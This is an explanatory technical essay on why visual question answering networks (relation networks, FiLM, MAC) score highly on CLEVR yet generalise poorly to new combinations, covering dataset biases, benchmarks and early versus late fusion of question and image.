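# Why visual question answering systems built for reasoning often fail to generalise: module layout, modularity and the fusion of language and image

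## Visual question answering and what it means to generalise

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image, where the question is in ordinary language. Given a photograph of a street, for example, a system might be asked what colour a bus is, how many people are at a crossing or whether it looks like rain. The task combines computer vision with language processing, and one practical use is helping blind people find out what is in front of them. Research grew quickly after *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced a dataset of some 205,000 photographs and about 614,000 questions, each answered by ten people.

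From 2016 on, many groups built VQA systems with parts designed for relating objects or reasoning in steps. Several of these systems reached 97 to 99% accuracy on CLEVR, a synthetic test of such reasoning. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) then tested the same kinds of system on questions that combined familiar phrases in new ways, and they often failed. It is hard to tell how much of this failure is due to the design of the network, partly because researchers use "generalise" to mean several different things.

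### The basic system

Most systems of the period extract features from the image and the question separately, then combine them to produce an answer (Kafle and Kanan, 2016, *Visual Question Answering*).

The image encoder is usually a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the picture and has already been trained to recognise objects in photographs. It can output a single list of numbers (a vector) for the whole picture, but more often it outputs a grid of vectors, say 14 by 14, each describing one patch. A third option is to run an object detector and keep one vector for each region that seems to contain an object. In *Answer Them All! Toward Universal Visual Question Answering Models*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2019) kept 36 regions for photographs and 15 for CLEVR's simpler scenes.

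The question encoder is typically a recurrent network, which takes in the words one at a time and produces a vector for the whole question. The system then combines the question and image representations, a step called fusion. It may place the two vectors end to end or multiply them number by number. With attention, it uses the question to weight each patch or region of the image, so that the patches around the umbrella count most when the question is about the umbrella. Any reasoning module, meaning a part designed to relate objects or carry out a step of reasoning, sits between the encoders and the final classifier, which picks one answer from a fixed list.

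The best network in the 2015 paper shows how little machinery this requires:

$$p(\text{answer}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}(\tanh(W_I x_I + b_I) \odot \tanh(W_Q x_Q + b_Q))\big)$$

The image vector $x_I$ has 4,096 numbers, and the question vector $x_Q$ has 2,048. The learned weights $W$ and $b$ reduce each to 1,024 numbers, and $\odot$ multiplies the results number by number. The MLP is a small network with two hidden layers, and the softmax turns its output into probabilities over the 1,000 most frequent answers. Those cover about 83% of the answers in the dataset, so the system cannot answer most of the other questions correctly. It scored about 58% on the test questions, while people scored 83%.

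### Why researchers came to doubt the scores

Those percentages are less impressive than they look. On the 2015 dataset, now known as VQAv1, a program that answers "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71% on those questions without reading them or looking at anything. Part of the reason is that "yes" really is the more common answer, though Kafle and Kanan put it at only 58% of cases. The scoring rule supplies the rest. An answer earns

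$$\min\left(\frac{\text{number of annotators who gave it}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

so three of the ten annotators are enough for full marks, and on more than 13% of the yes/no questions both "yes" and "no" clear that bar.

Clues in the wording also help with the other questions. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues trained a network that received the question without the image, and it scored 50.39% overall. Adding the image raised the score by about seven points, to 57.75%. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) traced where the clues come from. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87%, because the annotators could see the picture as they wrote and rarely asked about a clock tower, for example, unless the picture showed one.

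To fix this, they built a new dataset, VQAv2. For each question, they showed workers 24 images similar to the original and asked them to pick one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. A system that ignores the image must then get at least one of the two wrong. Workers could not find such an image for 22% of the questions, such as those about the colour of a banana, which is nearly always yellow. When trained on the old data, MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA competition, scored 60.36% on the old test data but only 54.22% on the balanced data. Training on the full balanced set recovered most of the loss. But a network with no access to the image still scored 43% after the same training, so plenty of the clues remained.

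Photographs pose a further problem that balancing does not solve. When a system gets a question about a photograph wrong, it may have failed to recognise an object, misread the question, lacked a piece of common knowledge or reasoned badly, and the score does not distinguish between these causes.

### CLEVR and its programs

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) dealt with this by generating all of its data. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its audience. Each image starts as a random list of three to ten objects, which graphics software renders as a picture. Every object has a shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), a size (small or large), a material (metal or rubber), one of eight colours and a position on the ground. The objects are easy to recognise, and outside knowledge does not help.

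The questions come from 90 templates, each with several wordings. A generator fills in the blanks, rejects questions that have no single referent or that contain unnecessary clauses, and samples so that the possible answers appear about equally often. Without the image, a network did no better than chance on questions about an object's colour, size, shape or material, but it still reached 42% on counting questions, where the balancing worked less well.

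Each question also carries a program, a sequence or tree of named steps that expresses its meaning. Because it comes with the dataset and no network has to guess it, researchers call it the ground-truth program. The CLEVR paper gives one for the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?":

`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))`

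Take a scene with a small brown cube in front, a grey cylinder in the middle and a large brown cube at the back. The program runs from the inside out:

1. `scene` returns all three objects.
2. `filter_shape(cylinder)` keeps the cylinder.
3. `unique` checks that exactly one object is left and passes it on. Had there been two cylinders, the question would have been ill-posed.
4. `relate(behind)` returns everything behind the cylinder, which is the large cube.
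5. `filter_shape(cube)` keeps the large cube.
6. `unique` again checks that a single object remains.
7. `query_color` returns "brown".

This program is a chain. To check whether a scene has as many large things as metal spheres, a program needs two chains that feed into one comparison, so it is a tree. Much of the later argument about network design concerns whether the network should have that shape too.

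A system could also answer the example correctly while ignoring the cylinder, because both cubes are brown. Johnson and colleagues looked for the shortest program that gives the right answer in each scene. They found that accuracy fell as this program grew longer, whereas the length of the full program did not have this effect. Even on CLEVR, then, a right answer to a long question is weak evidence of a long chain of reasoning. They also warned that a hand-built system that encodes CLEVR's rules might do well there and be useless anywhere else.

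### Four things called generalisation

The least demanding form of generalisation is success on *new examples of the same kind*. CLEVR's test set has 15,000 images not used in training and about 150,000 questions, of which only some 17,000 also occur in the training set. But the same generator produced both sets, using the same templates and mix of objects. The 97 to 99% scores all measure this in-distribution accuracy.

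A harder test uses new combinations of known parts, which may occur in the image. In the CLEVR Compositional Generalization Test, or CLEVR-CoGenT, the training scenes (Condition A) contain cubes only in grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders only in red, green, purple or cyan. The test scenes (Condition B) swap the two palettes. Spheres come in all eight colours in both conditions, so the test contains no new colour or shape. The strongest network that Johnson and colleagues tried, which used attention, named the colour of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time in Condition A and 51% in Condition B. This 34-point difference between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the shifted test is the generalisation gap. The networks named the colour of spheres about as well in both conditions, and on the material of cubes and cylinders the gap was 9 points for the attention network and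 nil for the others. So the networks could still recognise the colours, but they had learned to treat an object's shape as evidence of its colour.

A test can also recombine the parts in the question and leave the scenes unchanged. CLOSURE does this for CLEVR. GQA-SGL does it for photographs, with 200 questions that combine attributes and descriptions from the GQA dataset in ways that never occur in GQA. *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (2026) reports results on both kinds of test, using CLEVR-CoGenT, a 2016 benchmark still in use, for the image and GQA-SGL for the question.

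*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) tests how models handle *changed answer frequencies*. It re-splits VQAv1 and VQAv2 into new training and test sets, called VQA-CP for "changing priors". Agrawal and colleagues grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, then put each whole group into either training or test. The most common answer to "What sport" questions became "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. They also made sure that nearly all the words in the test questions occur in training. On the version made from VQAv1, MCB scored 34.39%, compared with 60.97% on the ordinary split. Neural module networks, which assemble a new network for each question, fell from 54.83% to 29.64%. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the cause is an extra question encoder in that design, which lets the network learn answer frequencies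 without using its modules.

The shift in VQA-CP is harsher than its name suggests. Because whole groups move together, the right answer to a test question was never right in training for questions with the same opening, apart from disagreements among annotators. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, add that the dataset has no validation split, so researchers mostly tuned their systems on the test set, and that some methods work only because their designers knew the answer frequencies would be reversed. Their benchmark leaves the training data unchanged and scores rare answers separately from common ones. That seems the fairer test because it scores the same trained network on both, whereas the VQA-CP figures compare two networks with the same design but different training data.

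Finally, researchers use "generalisation" to describe how well an architecture performs when it is retrained on a different kind of dataset. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with MAC, a network for multi-step reasoning. It scored 98% on CLEVR, but when retrained on VQAv2 it scored 54.35%, 13 points below BAN, a network developed for photographs. Nothing MAC learned from CLEVR's coloured shapes carries over, because the weights start afresh. The result is therefore evidence about how well a design suits a kind of data. A network could do badly on this test and still handle new combinations well, or the reverse.

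### Systematic generalisation

Systematic generalisation is success on new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. The idea is older than VQA. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) observed that some mental abilities occur together, a property they called systematicity. For example, any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English by memorising a huge phrase book would lack this property, because one can learn any entry in a phrase book without the rest.

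Their explanation was that sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and "loves" takes a noun phrase on either side, then anyone who knows the rule can understand both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". If each sentence were an indivisible unit, understanding one would not help with the other, just as understanding "rabbit" does not help with "tree". They held that thoughts work the same way, and concluded that the mind is not, at the level that matters to psychology, a neural network of the kind then being proposed, though a network might serve as the hardware for a system of symbols. This argument does not apply to single words. A person can know "cat" but not "deciduous conifer" without failing to be systematic, so a fair test of systematicity has to keep the vocabulary fixed, as CLEVR-CoGenT and CLOSURE do.

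*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that neural networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) re-examined a training method that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had offered as an answer to the challenge. They found that the trained model struggles with rules only slightly different from those in its training data. They conclude that the challenge to neural networks remains unmet, but that conclusion is much broader than this one finding.

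For VQA the question is narrower and easier to test. Bahdanau and colleagues define systematic generalisation as generalising to test questions that come from a different distribution than the training questions but obey the same rules of grammar and meaning. This definition makes it possible to measure generalisation without taking a view on the nature of thought. Humans set a high standard, at least informally. Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan (2019), in *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, point out that most people would recognise a purple dog the first time they saw one.

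### Inductive bias, and two explanations

Training data rarely determine which rule a network should learn. In CoGenT's Condition A, a network can read an object's colour off its surface, or it can first use the shape to narrow eight colours down to four. Both rules fit the training scenes, and only the swap shows which one the network learned. A learner's inductive bias is whatever inclines it towards one solution over another, independently of the data. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) give the example of a convolutional network, which applies the same filter everywhere in the picture. This builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. They also caution that a bias that does not match the task worsens results by ruling out solutions the learner needed.

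Designers can choose such biases. Agrawal and colleagues built a network, GVQA, in which the part that examines the image receives the question without its opening words. Because that part never gets "What color is the", it has little chance to learn that the answer is usually "white". A separate part works out from the full question that the answer should be a colour. GVQA did better on both versions of VQA-CP than the attention network they developed it from.

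A network may fail on new combinations because of how its parts connect. A question's program is a chain or a tree, and a network with a different structure has to approximate it, perhaps in a way that works only for the training questions. Neural module networks take their layout, meaning which modules they use and how these connect, from the program. Generic models such as MAC connect their parts the same way for every question. An experiment called SQOOP tests the effect of layout by connecting the same modules as a tree or as a chain.

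The problem may instead be how the network combines language and image. In the 2015 design, the encoder compresses the whole picture into one vector before the question influences it. If that vector no longer records which object was red and which was the cube, no later stage can recover that information, however well its modules fit together. Shrestha and colleagues cite earlier results in which fusing the question with local image features at an early stage helped with compositional reasoning.

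These accounts can both be true, but they predict different things. If the layout causes the generalisation gap, a new layout should narrow it even when the encoders and the fusion stay the same. If fusion causes the gap, changing where or how the question enters should narrow it even when the layout stays the same. Published systems seldom allow either comparison, because a new design tends to combine a new layout, a new fusion method and better image features. For that reason, Shrestha and colleagues gave every network they compared identical image features, which removes one of these three differences.

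## Relation networks, FiLM and MAC: general-purpose reasoning modules

Between June 2017 and March 2018, three groups published networks that each answered more than 95% of CLEVR's questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. All three are generic models that learn from images, questions and answers, without ground-truth programs. A relation network compares every part of the image with every other part. FiLM uses the question to adjust an ordinary convolutional network, with almost no special machinery. MAC works through the question in a fixed number of steps.

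### Relation networks

The best system that Johnson and colleagues tried on CLEVR, a network with attention, scored 68.5%. On questions that compare two objects, such as whether the cube is the same size as the sphere, it did about as well as a coin toss. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, suspected that such networks had no good way to relate objects, and built a module for that purpose:

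$$a = f_\phi\Big(\sum_{i,j} g_\theta(o_i, o_j, q)\Big)$$

Here $o_i$ and $o_j$ are vectors describing two objects, and $q$ is the question vector. The small network $g$ takes all three and outputs 256 numbers, which Santoro and colleagues call a relation. The module sums these outputs over all pairs, and a second small network, $f$, turns the total into a score for each possible answer.

In the earlier scene, a grey cylinder stands between two brown cubes. Both $i$ and $j$ run over these three objects, which gives nine ordered pairs, including each object paired with itself. For "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", $g$ could learn to output a code for the first object's colour when the first object is a cube, the second is a cylinder and the first is further back, and to output zeros otherwise. Only one of the nine pairs qualifies, so the sum is the code for brown, which $f$ translates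 into the answer. Training does not require this solution, and a real network may find a messier one.

The inductive bias lies in the form of the equation. Santoro and colleagues describe the capacity to compute relations as "baked into" the design. The same $g$ handles every pair, so whatever it learns from one pair applies to all the others. An ordinary network that took in all $n$ objects at once would have to learn the same comparison $n^2$ times, once for each pairing of inputs. The sum also doesn't depend on the order of the objects.

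An image does not come with a list of objects, so the relation network treats the cells of a grid as objects. Four convolutional layers, each of which halves the width and height, shrink a picture of 128 by 128 pixels to an 8 by 8 grid, and the network attaches each cell's coordinates. A cell might contain bare floor or pieces of two different cubes. The 64 cells form 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs, and $g$ has to run on every pair for every question. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of cells, so a 14 by 14 grid, which has 196 cells, would need 38,416. *Learning Visual Question Answering by Bootstrapping Hard Attention* (2018) describes a network that selects 64 of the 196 cells and compares only those. This network scored 98.8% while keeping the number of pairs at 4,096.

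Another drawback of working in pairs is that $g$ never receives three objects at once, though some questions link three. One CLEVR question starts from a big sphere, moves to a brown metal object on its left and asks for the size of a cylinder to the left of that. Giving $g$ triples would take a lot of computation, because 64 cells form 41,664 triples even if their order is ignored, by the formula in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020). The same paper warns that the more relations a network adds together, the more likely the irrelevant ones are to obscure the useful ones. A relation network therefore has to leave longer chains to $f$, or to the convolutional layers that come before the pairing.

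Even so, it scored 95.5% on CLEVR without pretrained image features. Its only extra help was random crops and slight rotations of the training images. On questions that compare attributes, it scored 97%, against 52% for the earlier attention network. Santoro and colleagues noticed that it tended to fail when one object hid another or when the answer depended on exact positions. But a version trained on an exact list of every object's properties and coordinates, instead of images, still scored only 96.4%, so difficulty extracting information from images cannot explain all of the errors.

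CLEVR does not sort its questions by how relational they are, so Santoro and colleagues also made a simpler dataset that does, called Sort-of-CLEVR. Each image has six flat shapes, each a square or a circle in a different colour. A non-relational question concerns one shape ("What is the shape of the gray object?"), while a relational one needs several ("What is the shape of the object that is farthest from the gray object?"). They gave the network the questions as short binary codes to remove any difficulty with language. The relation network scored above 94% on both kinds. When they replaced the relation module with an ordinary network that had as many layers and more weights, the system did equally well on the non-relational questions but reached only 63% on the relational ones. On questions about the closest or farthest shape it got 52.3%, where guessing between square and circle would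 give about 50%.

This is a good experiment because only the module changed. It showed that one particular alternative to the relational module fails, but Santoro and colleagues went too far in concluding that networks without a dedicated relational component may be completely incapable of such tasks. Within weeks, another group had beaten their CLEVR score without one.

### FiLM

That group was Perez, de Vries and colleagues (2017), who doubted in *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* that visual reasoning needs a specialised architecture. Their network scored 97.6%. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) then generalised the method in *FiLM* (Feature-wise Linear Modulation) and raised the score to 97.7%.

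Each filter in a convolutional network produces a grid of numbers, known as a channel or feature map, that records how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the image. A FiLM layer multiplies a whole channel by one number and adds another:

$$\mathrm{FiLM}(F_c) = \gamma_c F_c + \beta_c$$

$F_c$ is channel $c$, $\gamma_c$ is its scale and $\beta_c$ is its shift. A recurrent network turns the question into a vector, and a learned linear map turns that vector into a scale and a shift for every channel. The question affects the image processing only through these scales and shifts.

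Suppose one channel responds to red and another to blue, and the question is "How many red things are there?" The question encoder might set $\gamma = 3$ and $\beta = -1$ for the red channel, and both to 0 for the blue one. After a FiLM layer the network applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The channels then change as follows:

| Place in the image | Red channel before | Red channel after | Blue channel before | Blue channel after |
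|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 2.0 | 3 × 2.0 − 1 = 5.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Blue sphere | 0.2 | 3 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The blue sphere produced the largest number in the table before the FiLM layer, but only the red cube remains after it. The layer applied the same operation at every location in the image, and the result singles out one location because only that one contained red.

Real channels are rarely this tidy, but some come close. Perez and colleagues found one that seemed to detect grey and brown. FiLM changed it when a question mentioned particular colours, but not when colour was irrelevant. Across the validation questions, the scale $\gamma$ ranged from −15 to 19, with a sharp peak at zero, so the network often switches channels off. Most of the question's influence passes through $\gamma$. When Perez and colleagues replaced each $\gamma$ in the trained network with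 its average, so that it no longer depended on the question, accuracy fell by 65 points, compared with one point when they did the same to $\beta$.

The full network has four residual blocks with 128 channels each. FiLM uses the question to compute one scale and one shift per channel, or 4 × 128 × 2 = 1,024 numbers in total. In each block, convolutions compute new features, the FiLM layer scales and shifts them, the ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the block adds the result to its earlier features as a question-dependent correction. Finally, the network takes each channel's highest value across the image and passes these values to a small classifier.

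FiLM's designers wanted to build in as little bias towards reasoning as possible, arguing that a network made of general-purpose parts would be useful for more tasks. They had some success, as Dumoulin, Perez and colleagues (2018) found layers of this type in a surprising number of networks for other problems in *Feature-wise transformations*. A FiLM layer needs only two numbers per channel however fine the grid, so it also avoids the relation network's quadratic growth in computation. FiLM learned from only images, questions and answers, without data augmentation. The main version used pretrained image features, but one that learned from raw pixels scored 97.6%.

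Perez and colleagues thought FiLM had learned to reason in steps anyway. In a six-block version, they compared the scales and shifts that different questions produced. In the first block, questions that ask for a colour had similar values to questions that ask whether two colours match. By the last block, the values for these two types differed, while questions that ask whether shapes, sizes or materials match had similar values to one another. This fits a process that starts with the attribute and ends with the operation, but similar values do not establish what the network computes with them.

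Other results in the same paper make the step-by-step account harder to believe. The network still scored 97.3% on CLEVR with FiLM in the first block only, so that the question entered once. Another version used only 1 × 1 convolutions, which process each location in the image separately, and received no coordinates. It couldn't pass information between locations, yet it scored 95.3%, practically the same as the relation network, which is designed to compare them. This is probably because the pretrained features at each location already draw on a large area of the image, and so contain some relational information.

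### MAC

FiLM computes all its scales and shifts from a single vector for the whole question. Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, wanted a network that would take the question a piece at a time. Their MAC network (for Memory, Attention and Composition) is a chain of identical cells, usually twelve. Each cell has a control state, which represents what to do at this step, and a memory, which holds the result so far. Leaving out some details, cell $i$ computes

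$$c_i = \sum_s a_{i,s}\, w_s, \qquad r_i = \sum_k b_{i,k}\, x_k, \qquad m_i = W[r_i;\, m_{i-1}] + b$$

The first equation is the control step. The vectors $w_s$ represent the words of the question, each in its context, and the attention weights $a_{i,s}$ add up to 1, so the control state $c_i$ is a weighted average of the word vectors. The second equation is the read step, which does the same for the image. Each $x_k$ is the vector for one of the 196 cells in a 14 by 14 grid, and $r_i$ is the weighted average of these vectors. To set the weights $b_{i,k}$, the network combines each cell's vector with the previous memory, then measures how well the result matches the control state. The third equation is the write step, which merges $r_i$ with the old memory.

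To see how this might handle two steps, take the three-object scene again but paint the small cube in front blue, so that choosing the wrong cube gives the wrong answer. The question is still "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", and two cells are enough:

1. In the first cell, the control step puts most of its weight on "cylinder". The memory contains nothing useful yet, so the read step favours the part of the image that looks like a cylinder. The write step stores the grey cylinder.
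2. In the second cell, the control step moves to "cube" and "behind". The read step now compares each part of the image with the stored cylinder as well as with those words. The blue cube matches "cube" but is in front of the cylinder, so the weight goes to the large brown cube, which the write step stores.
3. The output classifier takes the final memory together with the question vector. The question is about colour and the memory describes a brown cube, so the answer is "brown".

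Hudson and Manning published attention maps that look much like this. In one, attention moves from a green ball to the red cylinder on its left and then to a yellow cylinder, skipping other red rubber objects that are not part of the chain. The control step does not have to follow the order of the words, and in several examples it worked backwards from the end of the question.

MAC is designed to favour breaking a question into a sequence of small operations. It also keeps language and image apart until the final classifier, which receives both. Inside the chain, the question affects the memory only by deciding where the attention goes, whereas a relation network feeds the question and the image into $g$ together. MAC scored 98.9% and, like the other designs, learns without programs, although it uses pretrained image features.

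Hudson and Manning tested which parts of the network mattered by removing them. When they used the whole question as the control state at every step, instead of attention over its words, accuracy fell to 80.7%. Merging control and memory into one state gave 93.9%. Longer chains helped up to about eight cells, which is better evidence of multi-step processing than there is for FiLM. Carrying old results forward in memory mattered much less. A version that overwrote the memory with whatever it had just read lost under a point, but the previous step still guided the reading, so the steps remained linked.

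MAC's structure helps most clearly when data are scarce. With all 700,000 training questions, MAC leads FiLM by only about a point. Hudson and Manning also trained MAC, FiLM and two older systems on a random tenth of the questions. MAC scored about 85%, while the others scored between 49% and 55%, not far above the 42% achieved by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. A suitable inductive bias should help more when there are fewer examples to learn from. But the test questions came from the usual CLEVR generator, so this experiment measures how fast a network learns CLEVR and doesn't test whether it can handle anything else.

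FiLM can pick out an object indirectly by scaling a channel, as the red cube example shows, and Perez and colleagues found that its final features came mostly from around the objects that mattered to the question. Hudson and Manning were therefore only partly right to argue that FiLM generalises less well because it scales each channel by the same amount across the whole image and so cannot direct the network to particular objects. FiLM does lack a way to pick out an object based on something found in an earlier step, unless its convolutions happen to learn one.

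### What a high score can and cannot establish

The published accuracies, in per cent, are as follows:

| | Overall | Counting | Comparing numbers | Comparing attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 86.7 | 86.5 | 96.0 |
| Attention network of 2016 | 68.5 | 52.2 | 73.5 | 52.3 |
| Relation network | 95.5 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 97.1 |
| FiLM | 97.7 | 94.3 | 96.8 | 99.1 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 97.1 | 99.1 | 99.5 |

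Researchers understandably took these numbers as a sign of reasoning. Johnson and colleagues had designed CLEVR to block the shortcuts that inflated scores on photographs, and the older networks failed on it. The new ones improved most on comparing and counting, where relational reasoning should help. All three also exceeded the human score, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The human score is based on a majority vote among three crowdworkers on each of 5,500 test questions. People lost most of their marks on counting and comparing numbers, plausibly through lapses of attention. CLEVR also defines "behind" by a strict geometric rule, which a network can learn from 700,000 training questions.

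The larger difficulty is that CLEVR's test set contains hardly any new kinds of object or pairs of kinds. Three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours make only 96 kinds of object, or 9,216 ordered pairs of kinds. The training set has 70,000 scenes with at least three objects each. That gives at least 420,000 ordered pairs of objects, an average of more than 45 examples of each pair of kinds. A network that had learned a separate rule for every pair of kinds could therefore score as well on in-distribution comparison questions as one that had learned what "same size" means. Only testing on combinations withheld from training could distinguish the two.

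Networks can also use cruder shortcuts to answer some CLEVR questions. One question asks what material the purple cube in front of the yellow metal sphere is made of. In its scene, only one purple cube is in the front half of the picture, so a network can find the cube without locating the sphere. When Johnson and colleagues excluded such questions, the attention network did markedly worse at naming attributes. A high score also doesn't show that the reasoning module is responsible for it. In *The Visual QA Devil in the Details*, Malinowski and Doersch (2018) reached 95.5% with a plain network that has no such module but, like relation networks and FiLM, brings in the question early.

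Some of the networks' mistakes are hard to reconcile with reasoning. In one scene, FiLM correctly counted one grey object and two cyan ones, but answered "yes" both when asked whether there were as many grey things as cyan things and when asked whether there were fewer. In another scene, the earlier version by Perez and colleagues counted two yellow and two cyan objects, but answered "no" when asked whether the numbers were equal, whether there were more yellow ones and whether there were fewer. A person who counts and then compares would not make these mistakes, so the networks seem to answer comparison questions without using their counts.

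Average accuracy can also hide failures that are easy to find. In *Measuring CLEVRness*, Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) trained a second network to move the objects in a scene so that a CLEVR model would change its answer. They rejected any move that altered the correct answer or took an object outside CLEVR's normal boundaries. Working on ten questions at a time, the second network reduced the relation network's accuracy from 93.2% to 80.5% and FiLM's from 96.2% to 83.9%. With a thousand questions at a time, it reduced accuracy by less than three points, so failures are much easier to find for a few questions than for many at once. Adding such scenes to the relation network's training data made it only slightly more robust.

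Hudson and Manning tested MAC on CLEVR-Humans, a set of questions that crowdworkers wrote about CLEVR images, and its accuracy dropped to 57.4%. FiLM scored 56.6%. After further training on 18,000 such questions, MAC reached 81.5% and FiLM 75.9%. The initial drop is poor evidence about systematic generalisation, because the questions contain words such as "caramel" and ideas such as shadows and reflections that no network could be expected to learn from CLEVR.

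These networks also struggled on tests with a fixed vocabulary, which are fairer. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) found that FiLM and MAC had error rates under 1% on a simple spatial task when training covered all pairs of objects, but made many more errors on new pairs. In CLOSURE, both often failed on familiar phrases in new combinations. The original FiLM paper had already reported a similar problem. After training on CoGenT's Condition A, FiLM scored 98.3% on new scenes with the same colour palettes, but 75.6% when cubes and cylinders swapped palettes.

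The training scenes had no cyan cubes, so Perez and colleagues then replaced the scales and shifts that the network produced for "How many cyan cubes are there?" They took those for cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres, three combinations that did occur in training. They could do this for about a third of the Condition B questions, and accuracy on those rose from 71.5% to 80.7%. The image side of the network did not change, so at least some of the information needed for the right answer was already in the image features, and part of the failure came from the way the question acted on them.

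## Early and late fusion: when the question meets the image

Relation networks and FiLM both use early fusion, meaning that they bring in the question before most of the processing of the image features, but they have little else in common. A relation network feeds the question vector into every comparison of two cells, while FiLM uses it to set scales and shifts from the first block on. In late fusion, the older arrangement, the network finishes processing the image before combining the result with the question. In a short 2018 workshop paper, Malinowski and Doersch measured how much the difference matters, using a network with no reasoning module.

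### One network, two places for the question

Both versions begin with the same two encoders. A small convolutional network turns the image into a 16 by 16 grid with 128 numbers at each of its 256 locations, and a recurrent network turns the question into a vector of 128 numbers. The remaining steps come in a different order:

- **Early fusion:** copy the question vector to every location and attach it to the image vector there → four layers of 1 × 1 convolutions → sum over all locations → classifier.
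- **Late fusion:** four layers of 1 × 1 convolutions on the image vectors alone → attach the question vector → sum over all locations → classifier.

If $h$ stands for the four layers, which treat each location separately, $x_k$ for the image vector at location $k$, $q$ for the question and $f$ for the classifier, the two versions compute

$$\text{early: } f\Big(\sum_k h(x_k, q)\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{late: } f\Big(\sum_k h(x_k),\ q\Big)$$

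In the late version, joining the question just before or just after the sum makes no real difference, since summing 256 copies of $q$ gives $256q$. The early formula is the relation network's formula with single locations in place of pairs.

These are the accuracies on CLEVR, in per cent. Johnson and colleagues trained the network in the first row, which never receives the image.

| | Overall | Counting | Existence | Comparing numbers | Naming attributes | Comparing attributes |
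|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 46.8 | 41.7 | 61.1 | 69.8 | 36.8 | 51.8 |
| Plain network, late | 58.0 | 51.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 54.4 | 55.8 |
| Plain network, early | 95.5 | 91.0 | 98.5 | 84.7 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Relation network with hard attention, late | 57.2 | 50.3 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Relation network with hard attention, early | 98.8 | 97.2 | 99.6 | 96.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
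| Stacked attention | 68.5 | 52.2 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 85.3 | 52.3 |

Introducing the question four layers earlier raised the plain network's accuracy by 37.5 points. The gain was 44 points on naming an attribute, 43 on comparing attributes and 39 on counting. With late fusion, the network was barely better at comparisons than one that had no image. All four of these networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread. Without it, the plain network scored 94.4% with early fusion and 56.3% with late fusion, so batch normalisation matters far less than where the question enters the network.

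The relation network's result is more surprising. This version selects a subset of the grid cells (hard attention) and compares only those. With late fusion it did no better than the plain network, so comparing pairs of cells did not help when the question came afterwards. Much therefore depended on the decision by Santoro and colleagues to give the question to $g$, which they made because the relations between small cubes are probably irrelevant to a question about a large sphere.

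With early fusion, the relational part helps only a little. In *Learning Visual Question Answering by Bootstrapping Hard Attention*, a network that summed its selected cells scored 94.7%, and one that compared them in pairs scored 96.9%. Most of the gain probably comes on questions that compare numbers, the only type on which the plain early-fusion network is clearly weak.

Stacked attention, the strongest of the networks that Johnson and colleagues tried, falls between the two arrangements. It uses the question to assign a weight to each cell of the grid, then takes the weighted average of the cells' image vectors. The question therefore enters before the network pools the image, but it affects only the weights. This is enough to find one object and name its colour, but it works poorly for counting, because the weights add up to 1 and the average of three identical red cubes is the same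 as one red cube. Malinowski and Doersch suggest that this design processes the combined features too late and too shallowly. Poor training may also explain part of its low score, because it reached 76.6% overall, and 75.4% on comparing attributes, when Santoro and colleagues retrained it with better settings.

### Why the timing might matter

In an example scene, a small blue cube is in front, a grey cylinder is in the middle and a large brown cube is at the back. The question is "What color is the cylinder?" With early fusion, $h$ receives the question at every location. It can output a code for the colour wherever there is a cylinder and zeros elsewhere, so the outputs sum to the code for grey.

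With late fusion, $h$ has to describe each location without the question. Suppose it uses one slot in its output for each colour and one for each shape. The sum then counts how often each occurs:

| Scene | Cubes | Cylinders | Blue | Grey | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube, **grey** cylinder, brown cube | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue cube, **brown** cylinder, grey cube | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

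The two sums are identical but the right answers differ, so no classifier can recover the cylinder's colour from this summary, however well it encodes the question. The summary is enough to answer "How many cubes are there?", but few CLEVR questions are that simple.

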